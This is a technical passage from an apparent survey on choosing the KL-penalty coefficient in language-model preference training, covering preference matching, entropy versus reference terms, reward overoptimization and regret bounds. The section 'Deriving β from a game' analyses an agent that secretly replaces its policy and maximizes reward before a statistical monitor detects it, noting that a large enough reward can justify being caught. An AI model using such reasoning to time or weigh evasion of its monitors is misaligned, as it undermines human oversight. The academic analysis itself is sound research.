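| 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The conditional method was better in every row. Xiao and colleagues report improvements of 29 percent for Llama at β = 1 and 41 percent for OPT at β = 0.1. Llama improved by only 13 percent at β = 0.1. They divide the rewards by β before computing the target, so results can be compared within a row but not between rows. All the models remained far from a perfect match. The conditional method also made Llama's responses more than twice as long at β = 1 and lowered their entropy from 1.05 to 0.79, although an entropy bonus is meant to increase variety.

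Part of the difficulty is that the method matches the probabilities of individual texts. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model nearly always made one of two sampled responses vastly more likely than the other, which they suggest is partly due to differences in length. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more moderate. Exact matching would also bring back the paraphrase problem.

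### Should a model reproduce rater shares?

Matching is most appealing for contested questions. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four answers get 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent support. If rewards reflect these shares and the reference policy is uniform, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the most popular answer more than 99.99 percent of the time. A widely used model that did this could reinforce the dominant view.

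The case for matching is weaker when disagreement comes from error. If 80 percent of raters recognize a correct answer, few people would want the model to give the wrong one 20 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a common preference dataset, and note that much of it may be random noise. If every pair had one better response and all raters were equally accurate, this rate would mean that each rater picks the better response about 75 percent of the time, and a matching policy would pick the worse one about 25 percent of the time. A lower β acts like a majority vote and removes most of these errors.

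Even when the disagreement is real, random answers may serve users badly. Suppose 60 percent of users want a formal reply and 40 percent want a casual one, and the model can't tell them apart. Always replying formally satisfies 60 percent. Replying formally 60 percent of the time and casually 40 percent of the time satisfies only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because the style of the reply is independent of the user's preference.

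Shares also don't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that an evenly divided result can come from people who are all indifferent or from two groups with strong opposing preferences. One comparison per person can't distinguish these populations, though two per person can under mild conditions. A matching policy would treat both populations the same, even if one response seriously harmed half of the people.

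### Separating variety from the pull of the reference

The KL penalty rewards entropy and text that the reference policy considers likely, with the same coefficient for both. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

To solve this, treat $r + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the reward. What is left is an entropy bonus with coefficient α, and its solution is the plain logit rule with temperature α:

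$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp(r(y)/\alpha)}{Z}$$

Setting α = β gives the usual anchored rule. The table shows how the two coefficients change the policy in the repair example.

| α (entropy) | β (reference) | "No" | "Yes, partly" | "Yes, fully" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

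Raising α alone moves the policy toward equal probabilities, while raising β alone favors "No", the most likely response under the reference policy. Raising the coefficient on the usual KL penalty combines both effects.

At α = 1, the policy uses the raters' odds without raising them to a power, as in preference matching, but the reference policy still has some influence. With β = 0.1, reference odds of a thousand to one count as only two to one.

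For a fixed β, raising α has the same effect as sampling whole responses from the ordinary optimal policy at temperature α/β. Slocum and colleagues compared this with the usual token-by-token temperature increase. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a modified version of DPO, keeping β at 0.1 and varying α/β from 1 to 11, and measured diversity across 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. The new method had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with token-level temperature on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. Against a wider set of sampling methods, it was best on six of the nine. High values of α/β lowered quality but didn't produce the nonsense that very high token-level temperatures did.

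More variety helped only on some tasks. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but on the hardest problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school exercises, the new method matched in 84 attempts what DPO achieved in 128. The best overall settings lay between α = β and α = 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that rater noise may explain why performance fell at higher α, since some sharpening of noisy preferences is useful.

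Other methods separate the two parts differently. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) puts an adjustable exponent in the loss for fitting preferences and uses a separate penalty, mainly to control the model on text outside the preference data. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximizes entropy while requiring the policy to meet a quality standard. If we measure quality by average reward, the solution is again a logit rule, but the developer sets the acceptable quality, which determines the temperature.

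### When the reward is flawed

Suppose the reward model is wrong about the repair. It still assigns rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but the true value is 1 for "Yes, partly" and 0 for the other two answers.

| β | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity (limit) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Zero (limit) | 2.00 | 0 |

Reward rises all the way down the table, but true value peaks at a β of about 1.1 and then falls. This is overoptimization, and for optimal policies we can say exactly when it starts. If $v$ is the true value of a response, then

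$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[v]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(v, r)$$

Lowering β improves true value as long as reward and true value are positively correlated among the current policy's own responses. This correlation can disappear as the policy changes, even if the reward model is accurate on the original model's responses. A developer can check the correlation by collecting new human judgments of the trained model's responses.

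In the classic experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. As the policies moved away from the original model, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed $d(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the small reward model. Adding a KL penalty resembled stopping early and did not improve the large model's score at a given KL divergence, though they cautioned that this might be sensitive to the training settings.

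In later work by Çağatan and Akgün, only one of two models collapsed at nearly the same KL divergence, so a universal safe distance seems unlikely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that more data won't always fix errors in the reward. If the reward is a linear function of fixed features of the text, it can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second.

Training for reasoning has moved toward weaker KL penalties or none. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, omits the penalty on the grounds that these models need to move far from their starting point. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that a rule that checks the final answer stays accurate wherever the policy goes, so the usual reason for the penalty no longer applies. This agrees with reading β as a measure of distrust in the reward. But such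 a rule checks only the final answer, and the penalty also protects qualities that the reward leaves out. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that training on preferences without regularization can reduce scores on mathematics benchmarks.

### Adjusting β during training or between examples

Some developers choose a target KL divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it, instead of fixing β. They must still choose the target, but it doesn't have to change with the units of reward. If the rewards become ten times as large, the procedure settles on a β ten times as large and the policy stays the same.

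Different prompts could also have different coefficients. To see what this would change, consider the optimal policy for every value of β and plot its average reward against its KL divergence. The slope of the curve at any point is β:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{d\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})} = \beta$$

β is therefore an exchange rate, the reward gained from the last small increase in divergence. With one β for all prompts, the exchange rate is the same everywhere, which gives the highest average reward for a given average divergence. Varying β makes sense only if a point of reward is worth more, or is more trustworthy, on some prompts than on others.

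*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varies β between preference pairs on this basis. Three language models rated how much the two responses differed in each of 59,960 pairs and how confident they were that the recorded preference was right. The product of these two scores, each between 0 and 1, set β between 0.03 and 0.3, so a pair got a high β only if the difference was large and the preference was clear. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, the method beat standard DPO, which used a single tuned β, on two of four models.

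He and colleagues describe a high β as enforcing a preference more strongly, which seems to contradict its role in the KL penalty. Both descriptions can be right, at different stages of training. DPO's push to widen the gap between the two log ratios is proportional to

$$\beta\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta m}}$$

where $m$ is the current gap. At the start, $m$ is zero and a β of 0.3 pushes ten times as hard as a β of 0.03. Once the gap exceeds about 10, the lower β pushes harder. At the optimum, if raters prefer one response 88 percent of the time, the gap is about 7 at β = 0.3 and 67 at β = 0.03. A high β for clear pairs therefore emphasizes them in a short run, but in a run that reached the optimum it would hold the policy closer to the reference on exactly those pairs.

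### Deriving β from a game

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a coefficient from a game between two players. An agent secretly replaces the reference policy with another policy and collects reward from each response. A monitor watches the responses and stops the agent once a statistical test indicates that they don't come from the reference policy. The test's false-alarm probability must be at most δ.

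When δ is small, the best test needs about log(1/δ)/KL responses on average to detect the replacement. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a divergence of 0.3 per response, that is about ten responses. The agent's total reward before detection is therefore about

$$\log(1/\delta)\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The false-alarm rate only multiplies the total, so the agent should maximize the ratio of reward to divergence. Call the highest possible ratio β\*. No policy can have an average reward above β\* times its divergence, and the best policy has exactly that much. So the best policy also maximizes

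$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta^* \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and the maximum is zero. The agent's best strategy is an ordinary KL-regularized policy, with a coefficient that comes from the game.

This replaces the choice of β with a choice of where to set the zero point of reward, which affects the ratio but not ordinary training. The game requires the reference policy to have a negative average reward, because otherwise the agent could keep that policy and collect reward forever without detection. Harris and colleagues therefore subtract the reference policy's average reward plus a margin ρ from the reward. They interpret ρ as the smallest improvement that justifies training.

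For a single prompt, β\* is then the value at which β log Z, calculated from the original rewards, equals the reference policy's average reward plus ρ. In the repair example, that average is 0.50, and β log Z is 0.62 at β = 2, 0.77 at β = 1 and 1.06 at β = 0.5. Margins ρ of about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.56 therefore give coefficients of 2, 1 and 0.5. The developer still has to choose one free parameter, but a minimum worthwhile improvement may be easier to think about than a temperature.

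To find β\*, Harris and colleagues start with a range of values and train a policy at the midpoint. If its regularized objective is positive, β is too low, and if it is negative, β is too high. They discard the wrong half of the range and repeat. Narrowing the range from between 0 and 1 to a width of 0.01 takes seven training runs.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B with the single prompt "Once upon a time" and a reward for longer responses. GPT-5-mini judged how coherent the stories were. The method selected policies near the bend in the trade-off between length and coherence, where further gains in length began to reduce coherence much more. A grid of β values with the same number of training runs sometimes missed this region. This evidence is only preliminary because the experiments used one prompt and a simple reward.

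The resulting policies were fairly easy to detect. A monitor that trained its own version of the agent's policy, without seeing the original, caught the Qwen model after 1.08 responses on average and the Llama model after 4 to 7. The game balances reward against detection, so a large enough reward can justify being caught almost immediately. The game also assumes the reward is accurate, so using β\* doesn't particularly protect against a flawed reward model.

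### What regret bounds say about β

Theorists have asked how quickly a learner can find the optimal regularized policy when it doesn't know the rewards in advance. They measure this by regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over $T$ rounds. KL-regularized regret measures the shortfall in the regularized objective, while ordinary regret measures it in reward alone.

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner who repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions with average rewards between 0 and 1. Ignoring minor factors, the bounds on regularized regret are

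| Penalty | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| β above √(K/T) | (K/β) log² T |
| β below √(K/T) | √(KT) |

They also prove nearly matching lower bounds. With a strong penalty, regret grows very slowly, while with a weak one it grows at the same rate as in the ordinary problem. The boundary between weak and strong falls as the amount of data increases. With 10 actions, it is β = 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and about 0.003 after a million, so the same coefficient can be weak in a short experiment and strong in a long one.

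The penalty changes the target as well as the speed of learning, so a higher β is not necessarily better. In the repair example at β = 2, a learner that followed the optimal regularized policy from the start would have no regularized regret. But its average reward would be 0.76, compared with 2 for the best response, so its ordinary regret would be about 1,240 after 1,000 rounds. Ji and colleagues note that low regularized regret does not guarantee low ordinary regret.

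Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, separates learning the whole policy from learning which response is best. Kang considers a learner that fits a reward model to comparisons, updates its policy with a KL penalty, and collects new comparisons from that policy. Earlier results bound its regularized regret by an amount that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang proves that if we judge only the response the reward model ranks first, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues, provided the best response to each prompt beats all others by some minimum amount. A developer who uses the reward model to select one response from many may therefore need less data than one who needs the right probability for every response.

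Kang assumes that the learner can represent the true reward, as do Zhao and colleagues. Their bounds describe how errors from limited data shrink, but they don't help set β when the reward model would stay wrong no matter how much data it gets.

### A procedure for choosing β

No formula removes the need to test several values, but the results above suggest how to make the test informative.

1. Fix the units of reward. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, check on held-out comparisons that raters prefer the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 88 percent when they differ by 2. For other rewards, report how much scores typically vary between responses to the same prompt. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

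2. Check the reference policy by sampling from it. If it gives a good response with probability $p$, a policy that always gives a good response must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/$p$), which is 1.6 for $p$ = 0.2 and 13.8 for one in a million. If good responses hardly ever appear, further training on examples is likely to help more than a lower β.

3. Train with several values of β, spaced by a constant factor such as 3, and save each model at several points during training. Comparing models at equal KL divergence shows whether changing β did anything that stopping earlier would not have done.

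4. Report reward and KL divergence together for every run, along with a measure of quality that training did not use. State whether the divergence is per token or per response. Choose β by the independent measure, since reward should rise as β falls even when quality is getting worse.

The reported reward and KL divergence also provide a check on training. If two runs each reached the maximum of their objective, the difference in their average rewards divided by the difference in their KL divergences must lie between their two values of β. In the repair example, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises the average reward by 0.53 and the divergence by 0.76, a ratio of 0.70. A ratio well outside the range means that at least one run did not reach its optimum, so its configured β does not describe the policy it produced.
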